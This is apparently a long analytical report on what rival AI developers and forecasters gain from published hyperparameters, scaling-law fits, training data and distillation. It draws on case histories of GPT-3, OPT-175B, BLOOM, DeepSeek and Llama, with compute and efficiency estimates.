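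The loss diverged repeatedly, and each time the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. It also tightened the limit on the size of each update and briefly tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled. The doubled learning rate may have caused some of the divergence, but Meta also stored the weights in a 16-bit number format (float16) that can overflow, and we can't tell the two causes apart from this run.

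The team lost more time to hardware failures, which led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. *opt 175b*, a set of notes on Meta's logbook, calculates that the job ran only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. The 33 days of training therefore took 56 to 64 days, and a list of hyperparameters couldn't have shortened that delay.

Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on average. It fell behind when the prompt included examples.

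### BLOOM

BigScience copied more selectively. Its report, *BLOOM* (2022), credits the settings to its own experiments, the GPT-3 paper and Kaplan's scaling laws. All six learning rates in the BLOOM family, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, match those of the GPT-3 models with the most similar layers. The team ran its own comparisons of layer designs on models with 1.3 billion parameters and of training objectives on models with 6.7 billion.

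BigScience also ran trials with 104 billion parameters, and these diverged beyond recovery. The team tried other optimizer settings, weight decay and update limits, but none helped. It suspected float16 was the cause and switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of numbers. The final run had a single spike in the loss and recovered quickly. BigScience had also added a normalization layer that made training more stable but lowered test scores, and it later wondered whether bfloat16 had made the layer unnecessary. A competent team with good hyperparameters could still have wasted a large run because it didn't know one fact about number formats.

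Step Law gives a way to check the settings these projects used:

| Model | Learning rate used | Step Law | Batch used (tokens) | Step Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.6 × 10^(−4) | 0.58 × 10^(−4) | 3.2 million | 2.1 million |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.97 × 10^(−4) | 3.1 × 10^(−4) | 3.15 million | 2.7 million |
| OPT-175B | 1.2 × 10^(−4) | 0.58 × 10^(−4) | 2 million | 2.1 million |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 0.6 × 10^(−4) | 0.61 × 10^(−4) | 4.2 million | 2.3 million |

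The match for GPT-3 and BLOOM is surprisingly close, given that the formula was fitted to models with at most a billion parameters. It may be a coincidence, since DeepSeek's rule gives 3.6 × 10^(−4) for GPT-3, six times what OpenAI used. Both formulas give a learning rate for GPT-NeoX-20B three to five times higher than the one used, which suggests that it was too low, but nobody has retrained the model to check.

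### How much the replicators still spent on experiments

In projects that had GPT-3's settings, final runs accounted for about half or less of emissions or energy use. BigScience estimates that the final BLOOM run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions, with the rest coming from intermediate runs, evaluation and other processes. For OPT-175B, the share was about half. Meta's next project, *LLaMA* (2023), used 2,048 GPUs for about five months and consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours. The final runs of the four released models took about 29% of that energy. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) also cites evidence that smaller development runs can account for at least half of a model's footprint.

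Cottier's 8% is a percentage of total compute, so its size relative to the final run depends on these shares. It equals about 16% of the final run for a project like OPT-175B and about 22% for one like BLOOM. In Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute, so 8% of the total would equal more than four-fifths of the compute used for all final runs. A published learning rate can't plausibly save that much. Most of the total now goes to research that GPT-3's imitators weren't doing, so an estimate from 2022 can't simply be applied to a large laboratory's compute budget today.

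### Tokens per parameter from GPT-3 to 2026

The use of published rules for dividing compute is easier to trace than the use of published learning rates, because many developers report both the size of their models and the amount of training text.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
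| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| LLaMA, largest | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2, largest | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
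| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |

A rival can only use a new law for splitting compute between model size and data if it learns of the law before choosing a model size. When DeepMind published the Chinchilla law in March 2022, BigScience was already training BLOOM and could no longer change the model's size. Reaching the law's 20 tokens per parameter would have required 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times BigScience's dataset. BigScience instead added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter.

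A year after Chinchilla, Meta's largest LLaMA model had almost exactly the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. But by 2024, Meta was training its 70-billion-parameter model on about ten times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. The ratio is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Kakao plans to train its 155-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which is about 590 tokens for each parameter in use at a time but only 65 for each parameter in total.

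### Did a mistaken law mislead rivals for two years?

Kaplan's law, which favoured larger models over more text, went uncorrected from January 2020 to March 2022. Judging by the models of that period, developers seem to have believed it. Black and colleagues wrote at the time that the discovery that larger models improve predictably had led to a great deal of work on scaling them up, to more than 500 billion parameters.

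Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula shows roughly how much compute the mistake wasted. It gives GPT-3 a loss penalty of 0.059 for its 175 billion parameters and 0.132 for its 300 billion training tokens. The total is 0.191, compared with 0.175 for the best model trained with the same compute. Since the lowest possible total falls with compute C as C^(−0.178), an optimal model could have reached 0.191 with (0.191/0.175)^(−1/0.178) = 0.61 of the compute. That model would have had about 41 billion parameters, so running it would also have taken less than a quarter of the compute. The same calculation for BLOOM gives 0.65. These estimates are rough because the formula fits poorly at so few tokens per parameter, and because both models used different data and tokenizers from DeepMind's.

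By this estimate, the wrong model size wasted 35–39% of a final run. The saving Cottier estimates from published hyperparameters comes to 16–22% of a final run for the same kind of project. A rival that copied both the settings and the model size from OpenAI may therefore have ended up worse off than one that worked out both correctly for itself.

But rivals might have made the same mistake without Kaplan's law. Meta chose 175 billion parameters because it wanted a model comparable to GPT-3, and would have done so regardless of the law. BLOOM's dataset held only 341 billion tokens. EleutherAI avoided the error that better-funded developers made, training on 24 tokens per parameter before DeepMind published its scaling results. It only had enough hardware for a model with 20 billion parameters, and it kept training because the loss was still falling.

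The law also misled OpenAI, which published it, and DeepMind. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-3, and DeepMind trained Gopher on even fewer tokens per parameter. The mistake slowed the whole field for about two years, so it probably did little to change any rival's distance from the leaders.

### Why some developers refit the laws

DeepSeek fitted its own allocation law before training its first large model, although DeepMind's had been public for almost two years. Its DeepSeek LLM paper pointed out that earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, and that many had not described their hyperparameters fully enough for readers to tell whether every run was well tuned. DeepSeek therefore first worked out formulas for learning rate and batch size, then used them in the runs for its allocation fit.

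DeepSeek found that the best model size grew with compute raised to the power 0.450 on an early version of its dataset and 0.524 on a later one. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference changes the best model size by a factor of 1.7. A company that keeps improving its data may therefore need to refit even its own scaling law.

Meta did the same for Llama 3, using budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Meta estimated from its fit that the optimal model for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model it built had 405 billion parameters. Meta wanted to predict benchmark scores as well as loss, and it considered laws based on small budgets unreliable.

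Reusing Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients for that run would have given a model with about 620 billion parameters. If Meta's own fit was right, and the loss curve is shaped like Chinchilla's, training the larger model would have wasted about 6% of the compute, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A hundred runs at the top of Meta's test range would have used less than half that much. For a developer of this size, a refit saves more compute than it uses, even if it corrects a published law only slightly.

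### What a refit costs rivals of different sizes

Step Law is a useful upper case for the cost of finding a formula, because its grid was so large. Li and colleagues do not report the total in FLOP, but they list the size and token count of 18 dense and 16 mixture-of-experts configurations, which is enough for an estimate:

1. Training each dense configuration once takes 6ND, which adds up to 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The mixtures of experts add 0.46 × 10^21, counting only the parameters used for each token.
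2. If the 3,700 runs were spread evenly over the 34 configurations, each had about 109 runs. The total is 109 × 2.56 × 10^21 = 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
3. The same assumption implies 85 trillion training tokens, compared with the reported 100 trillion. Scaling up to match gives 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Finding Step Law took an estimated 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on measuring the energy used in training, gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

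Nearly a million H800 hours would allow about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, a typical rate for a large run. By the estimate above, the experiments reached only about 8% of peak, perhaps because small models and small batches leave much of a chip idle. A rival that rents its hardware by the hour should use the figure of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Work to repeat | Compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10^23 run | Share of a 10^25 run | Share of a 10^26 run |
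|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues' allocation fit, with tuning | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.36% | 0.0036% | 0.00036% |
| Step Law with 28% of the runs | 8 × 10^22 | 80% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Step Law in full | 3 × 10^23 | 300% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Step Law in full, by hardware time | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1,400% | 14% | 1.4% |

The row for 28% of the runs follows Schaipp's finding that a better fitting method recovers the batch-size formula from about that many.

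Without Step Law's formula, a rival with 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute, would either guess its settings or tune a small proxy model and transfer the settings from it. Tuning a proxy took 5–7% as much compute as the final run in earlier examples, so the formula saves this rival at most about 7% of its run, or whatever a bad guess would have wasted. It doesn't save the 300% of a run needed to repeat Step Law's experiments, because the rival would never repeat them. This rival also depends most on the formula being right, because it has the least compute for checking it.

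A rival planning a final run of 10^25 FLOP could rediscover the formula with roughly 1–3% of that run's arithmetic, or up to 14% of its hardware time. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the share is negligible. Li and colleagues' bill of just over $1 million is about 0.7% of MiniMax's annual spending on research and development compute and 0.02% of Anthropic's in 2025.

These shares fall as the rival grows because the grid stays the same size, whereas Cottier's 8% assumes that the search grows with the final run. Both can apply to the same developer. A laboratory planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would be extrapolating Step Law to more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it, so it would want larger tests too. Testing ten learning rates, each with 1% of the final run's compute, takes 10% of that run's compute at any scale.

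The settings of a finished model of similar size could replace those larger tests, but Step Law can't. In 2020, OpenAI published the learning rate and batch size it had used at 175 billion parameters, which its imitators could then copy. Developers of small and medium-sized models can still get such settings from public recipes. At the frontier, rivals have to run the tests themselves when the leading companies keep their settings private.

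## Measured gains from allocation, architecture and data

A disclosure can also make a rival's final run more efficient. Two recent experiments make it possible to compare the compute-equivalent gains from allocation, architecture and data. Both used small models and public methods, so they offer little direct evidence about what closed frontier laboratories know.

### From LSTMs to modern transformers

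Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back an older version of one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were small:

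- Normalizing a layer's inputs instead of its outputs gave a gain of 1.87.
- Rotary position encoding, a newer way of telling the model where each token sits in the text, gave 1.44.
- SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains for four such changes gives 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, the gain was only 1.33, or 2.7 if they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suspect that the older parts work better with each other than inside a modern model. They also found that papers introducing a method report larger gains than later papers that test it against others. A rival that combines the gains claimed in published architecture papers will therefore overestimate the total improvement.

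The larger gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At the smallest scales, a modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient. The gap widened with compute C, because the reducible part of the loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and only as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their trend-based figure for a leading model in 2023, and divided the total gain as follows:

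- 352 from moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's law,
- 3.7 from moving from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's,
- 2.6 from smaller changes, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, which they took from other papers.

Together these give a gain of about 3,360. The mixture-of-experts estimate accounts for most of the 2.6 and leaves about 1.3 for everything else.

The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

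### Why the allocation gain grows with compute

The 3.7 for allocation comes from a calculation, not a training run. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula was true and worked out what a developer would lose by following Kaplan's law:

1. In their version of Kaplan's law, the developer chooses N = 3.6 × 10^(−6)·C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6 × 10^4·C^0.27 tokens. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that is about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens.
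2. The Chinchilla formula gives this model a penalty of 0.093 for its size and 0.433 for its limited data, a total of 0.526 above the irreducible loss.
3. An optimally sized model would reach the same loss with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.
4. The gain is 1.3 × 10^22 / 3.5 × 10^21 = 3.7.

Under Kaplan's law, the training text grows too slowly as compute increases. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the data penalty by only 16%, while the best allocation cuts the whole penalty by 30%. The shortage of text therefore wastes a growing share of the budget. At very large budgets, the gain from using the best allocation instead grows roughly as the square root of compute.

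Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's rounded coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues have since corrected. Repeating the calculation with the refit gives smaller gains:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain, published coefficients | Gain, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.8 |

The lower figure would not change the overall total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues get the 352 by removing the allocation gain from the gain of a well-proportioned transformer, so a smaller allocation gain would mean that more of the total is credited to the transformer.

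They also warn that the allocation analysis is not causal evidence, because it assumes that developers would have followed Kaplan's law exactly, and OpenAI did not. Following the law with GPT-3's compute would have meant training about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which by the refit would have taken 5.5 times as much compute as necessary. GPT-3 as OpenAI built it took only about 1.6 times as much. The value of the correction to a real developer was probably closer to 1.6 times than to 5.5.

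Correcting Kaplan's law helped small developers very little. At 10^20 FLOP, following the law wastes no more than about a fifth of the compute budget, which helps explain why the mistake lasted for two years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that it went unnoticed because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The second explanation is weaker, since Porian and colleagues later found the right exponent with about 0.1% of GPT-3's compute.

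### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets. Loss is a poor measure for comparing them because a model can reach a low loss on simple, predictable text without learning much. They instead cite the DCLM team's 2024 claim of a tenfold efficiency gain from its public web dataset. In the same comparison, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

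In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that measured the effects of changes in model recipes and training data. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which collects pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a scrape of the whole web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

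At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer model recipe a gain of 3.7. The recipe gain covers changes to the optimizer, normalization, position encoding, initialization and other components. It excludes allocation and is unrelated to Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3.7 for allocation.

The two gains overlap. Multiplied together they would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They consider the gains mostly independent because a regression that adds a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But two improvements can raise test scores by the sum of their separate effects and still save much less compute together than their separate gains suggest.

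Some of the results are also noisy. GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, and the Pile, a 2020 dataset that mixes 22 sources including legal opinions and patents, did worse than OpenWebText. The Pile probably did poorly because the tests were general multiple-choice questions, which legal opinions and patents do little to prepare a model for. Different data would do better on a programming benchmark. Patel and Han note that the gains depend on which tests and datasets they chose.

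### The tuning that the comparisons take for granted

Patel and Han tuned the model size and learning rate for each recipe before comparing them. For every combination of recipe and dataset, they tried different model sizes at each compute budget and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text. They also swept the learning rate at five combinations of model size and token count and fitted a formula to the results. The formula has the same exponents for all recipes but a separate starting value for each.

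This was a sensible way to isolate the effects of architecture and data, but it applied what developers learned about allocation in 2022, and a freshly tuned learning rate, to GPT-2's 2019 recipe. A rival without that knowledge would have trained a worse model, and the experiment can't show how much worse. The gains of 12.0 and 3.7 therefore apply to a developer that already knows how to size and tune its models.

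OLMo-2 was the exception because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had published the best settings for small versions of the model. Patel and Han used those settings instead of searching for their own, and checked at one compute budget that they were close to the best. The published hyperparameter formula therefore saved them a search, but their results do not include this saving.

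Tuning can also change a measured architecture gain. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on settings published in 2017, which included dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout helped when datasets were small and models saw the same text repeatedly. With plenty of web text it did harm, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted line for LSTMs, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute:

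((6.5 − 1.9)/(5.9 − 1.9))^(1/0.067) = 1.15^14.9 ≈ 8.

One outdated setting therefore did about as much harm as using an LSTM instead of a transformer at that scale. A competent team would have found the problem quickly, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Byrnes assumes something similar about the whole field when he writes that developers' hyperparameters have always been roughly optimal, apart from the Kaplan mistake. If he is right, measurements of progress will barely reflect better tuning knowledge, however much developers spend searching for good settings.

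### How much more data matters than small design changes

Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The review starts from the puzzle that this rate compounds to a factor of about a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs.

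Ho thinks both better data and scale-dependent changes such as the transformer explain the gap, though he isn't sure the numbers add up. He cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress came from data, as developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Ho notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a design that helps only at larger scales. He finds Gundlach and colleagues' results suggestive but doubts such a long extrapolation, and he would like a larger experiment that also measures the effects of data and later stages of training.

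Byrnes is more sceptical about design changes. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient software and 8 to better data. He chose these numbers to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so they show that his view is consistent with nanochat's cost but don't test it. He also says he has no experience of training language models.

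Critics in the comments on his post raised two main objections:

- One commenter listed innovations in recent open models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2. One of the paper's authors replied that these came after the period it covers, which ends in mid-2023.
- The same commenter, who wrote much of the text with an AI model, pointed out that Gopher matches two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the HellaSwag sentence-completion test with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher is older and has far too many parameters for its training text, while Cerebras-GPT follows Chinchilla's rule.

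Byrnes replied that Gopher's data could explain its advantage, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much book text as the public dataset used to train the other two models. Better tuning could also explain it, and outsiders can't test either explanation without DeepMind's data. In either case, knowing the right allocation did not make up for what DeepMind had not published.

These sources agree that small design changes have had modest effects on efficiency at small scales. The evidence that data has had a larger effect is thinner. Patel and Han measured data's effect directly, Byrnes and Ho argued from other evidence that it was larger, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it.

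It is also unclear whether the ranking holds for large models. Patel and Han's largest compute budget was over 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat what remains, which can do more harm than including some lower-quality text. Design changes may become more important at scale, because many keep long runs stable or let a model use more chips and longer inputs, and these benefits hardly appear at 10^19 FLOP.

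Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026) found that small design choices can together make a model much harder to adapt to long documents. Llama 3 adapts unusually easily, but researchers had struggled to tell whether this was due to its architecture or its training, because Meta had released the weights but not the training data.

### From efficiency gain to disclosure value

The table compares the gains from each kind of disclosure. The figures for hyperparameters and GPT-3 use the Chinchilla refit. No two rows share exactly the same test and starting point, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

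| What a rival learns | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| To use a transformer | 352 | An LSTM, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| To increase data along with model size | 2.4 to 3.7 | Kaplan's law, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| To increase data along with model size | 1.6 | GPT-3 as OpenAI built it |
| The best learning rate and batch size | 1.3 | DeepSeek's rule, for a billion parameters |
| Four small design changes | 1.3 to 2.7 | An early transformer |
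| The model recipe of 2025 | 3.7 | GPT-2's recipe, at 10^19 FLOP |
| The public data of 2025 | 12.0 | OpenWebText, at 10^19 FLOP |

The table shows much larger gains from data than from hyperparameters, but only for someone who had been using the older method. Google published the transformer in 2017, so explaining it to a rival in 2026 would save the rival nothing. The same is true of Chinchilla's allocation rule. Every gain in the table comes from public information, because the experimenters could only test methods and datasets they had access to. A closed laboratory's unpublished data or design could be worth much more or much less than these gains.

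A rival can also rediscover many small improvements cheaply. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A 1.33-fold gain would take about 29 such improvements and cost about $72,000. On a $10 million training run, the same gain would save about $2.5 million. Publishing the design would save the rival closer to $72,000 than $2.5 million, because the rival could otherwise pay for the research itself and still keep most of the $2.5 million. Work on a large model would cost more, since the tests need more compute and some tricks that work on small models fail on large ones, but the cost of rediscovery would still limit what a disclosure can save.

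Data is different because a rival can know exactly what it needs and still be unable to get it. DeepMind described the mix of text it used for Gopher, including the share from books, but did not release the 2.1 terabytes of book text. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla formula and fitted it to models trained on text with varying amounts of artificial noise. The formula predicts how far cleaner text reduces the model size and compute needed, which can help a developer decide how much to spend on cleaning data. A rival would still have to find or produce the text, and the predictions may not hold for low-quality web pages, which differ from text with random errors.

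Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A rival could rebuild something similar from a detailed description of the filter or the code to run it. The same description would help a rival much less if the data were licensed books or material that a company paid experts to write.

### Distillation and its critics

A rival may also be able to copy a leader's data by using the leader's product. In distillation, as developers now use the word, a company sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as a form of synthetic data.

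Patel drew on this in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (first titled "The sample efficiency black hole"), to explain how rivals catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel thinks the gap is small because data drives most progress and rivals can distill it from public interfaces. He argues that they would find it harder to catch up if most progress came from hyperparameters, training tricks or small architectural improvements, which can't be distilled this way.

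The ranking in the table would reverse for a rival with access to a leader's model. Such a rival could already obtain much of the valuable data, so publishing the data would help it less than the gain of 12.0 suggests. Publishing hyperparameters would help relatively more, because the model's answers don't reveal them.

However, the lag could also be short if the tricks matter a great deal but are easy to find again. Rivals might catch up quickly because they rediscover the tricks themselves or learn them from papers and new employees. For example, a developer who can find a good learning rate by tuning a small proxy model doesn't need a leak.

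Patel's later experiment with Han doesn't settle the question either, because it measured the effect of web text used in the main stage of training. A rival can collect millions of worked solutions through an interface, but collecting trillions of tokens would be expensive. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the amount of text SmolLM3 was trained on would cost $112 million. Distillation is better suited to the smaller amounts of specialized data that developers use later in training.

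Readers replying to the essay challenged other parts of it. One who works on open research described frontier models as the product of "a series of magical tweaks to complex recipes". If so, knowing the recipe matters more than Patel allows. Another predicted that the advantage would go to whichever company gathered the rarest expert data fastest, which suggests that some data is hard to copy. A third wrote that the hard part is judging which examples are worth collecting, and that this judgement doesn't leak through an interface. Patel's replies discussed the direction of AI research and didn't address these points about copying.

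The effect of distillation also depends on who is doing it. In an early example cited by Ho, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation let the follower approach an existing model, but Ho notes that it doesn't let a leader with the same compute reach higher capabilities. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that even some followers don't need it. Losing access would temporarily set back the labs that rely on it, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies such as ByteDance, which have their own data.

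Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, points out that the best open-weight models are now also strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to distill from than closed models because developers can modify them. If a closed company cut rivals off from its model's answers, they could therefore still distill from the best open model.

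## What forecasters gain from published fits

Forecasters use scaling-law fits to predict how well a planned model will perform, guess how much compute went into a closed one, measure how fast algorithms improve, and predict when far more capable systems will arrive. Unlike rivals, they usually have no training run of their own, so they can't test a borrowed formula on small models before relying on it. They also tend to extrapolate further. Nearly all the coefficients available to them come from public recipes. OpenAI and Meta have described fits to their own closed models, but without giving the coefficients.

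### Predicting the loss of a planned model

The clearest evidence that a developer can predict the result of a frontier run comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same method as GPT-4, measured their final losses and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the big run started, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

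OpenAI did not publish a, b or c, or the model's size, training compute or hardware. It plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Dividing compute by a constant changes a but not b or c, so anyone who traced the dots in the chart, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with DeepMind's, could estimate the exponent b and the floor c. But both numbers describe loss on a private collection of code, so they are of little use for estimating loss on ordinary text or for another company's model. Outsiders mainly learned that this kind of prediction can work across a factor of 10,000 in compute.

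Forecasters who fit a scaling curve themselves have to account correctly for the irreducible loss, the level that loss approaches as scale increases. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from six open Pythia models with and without this term. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

Ignoring the loss floor makes a forecast too low, as the refitted Chinchilla formula shows. For an optimally sized model, the formula gives a loss of 2.629 at 5.76 × 10^19 FLOP and 2.175 at a hundred times more. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts 2.175²/2.629 = 1.80 after another factor of 100, which is Gopher's budget. The formula itself gives 1.97 at that budget, and its floor is 1.817, so by the formula no model could reach 1.80.

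### Estimating the compute behind a closed model

Many forecasts start from a record of how much compute past models used, and developers often don't disclose it. If a developer reveals the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, a forecaster can assume that it followed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, and

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

Models whose token counts are public show how well this works:

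| Model | Parameters | Compute by 120N² | Compute by 6ND | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 12 times too high |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 405 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too low |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 11 times too low |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 190 times too low |

An estimate of training compute that uses a model's parameter count and assumes 20 tokens per parameter is off by whatever factor separates the model's real ratio from 20. Overtraining makes the estimate too low, especially for small models. Knowing the developer's own allocation law would not help much, because developers overtrain by such different amounts. Knowing the token count would fix the error, because forecasters can calculate compute from parameters and tokens.

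Closed developers now often withhold the parameter count too. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, and *Life After Llama*, a news article on Meta's closed model Muse Spark, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods among the details Meta left out. Forecasters can then try to estimate training compute without a scaling law, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining therefore took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. If the true share was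 30% or 50%, the estimate is off by no more than a third.

### Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Forecasters also use the form of the Chinchilla law to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They assumed that a parameter or a token is worth more each year, by a constant percentage:

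L = E + A/(N·e^(α′t))^α + B/(D·e^(β′t))^β,

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of parameter and data efficiency. Each rate gives a doubling time, ln 2/α′ or ln 2/β′. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the rates add up. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the doubling time for compute efficiency would be 1/(1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

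Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The formula assumes that every developer improves at the same rate on the same schedule, but some developers are ahead, and the quality of a developer's algorithms may affect how much data and compute it decides to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this biases the estimate. Suppose a company with unusually good algorithms can lead the market with a modest dataset, while a weaker one needs a huge dataset to keep up. Models trained on more data will then look only slightly better, so the fit gives data too small an exponent. The estimated rate of progress is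 the yearly improvement divided by that exponent, so the rate comes out too high. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, the rate comes out too low.

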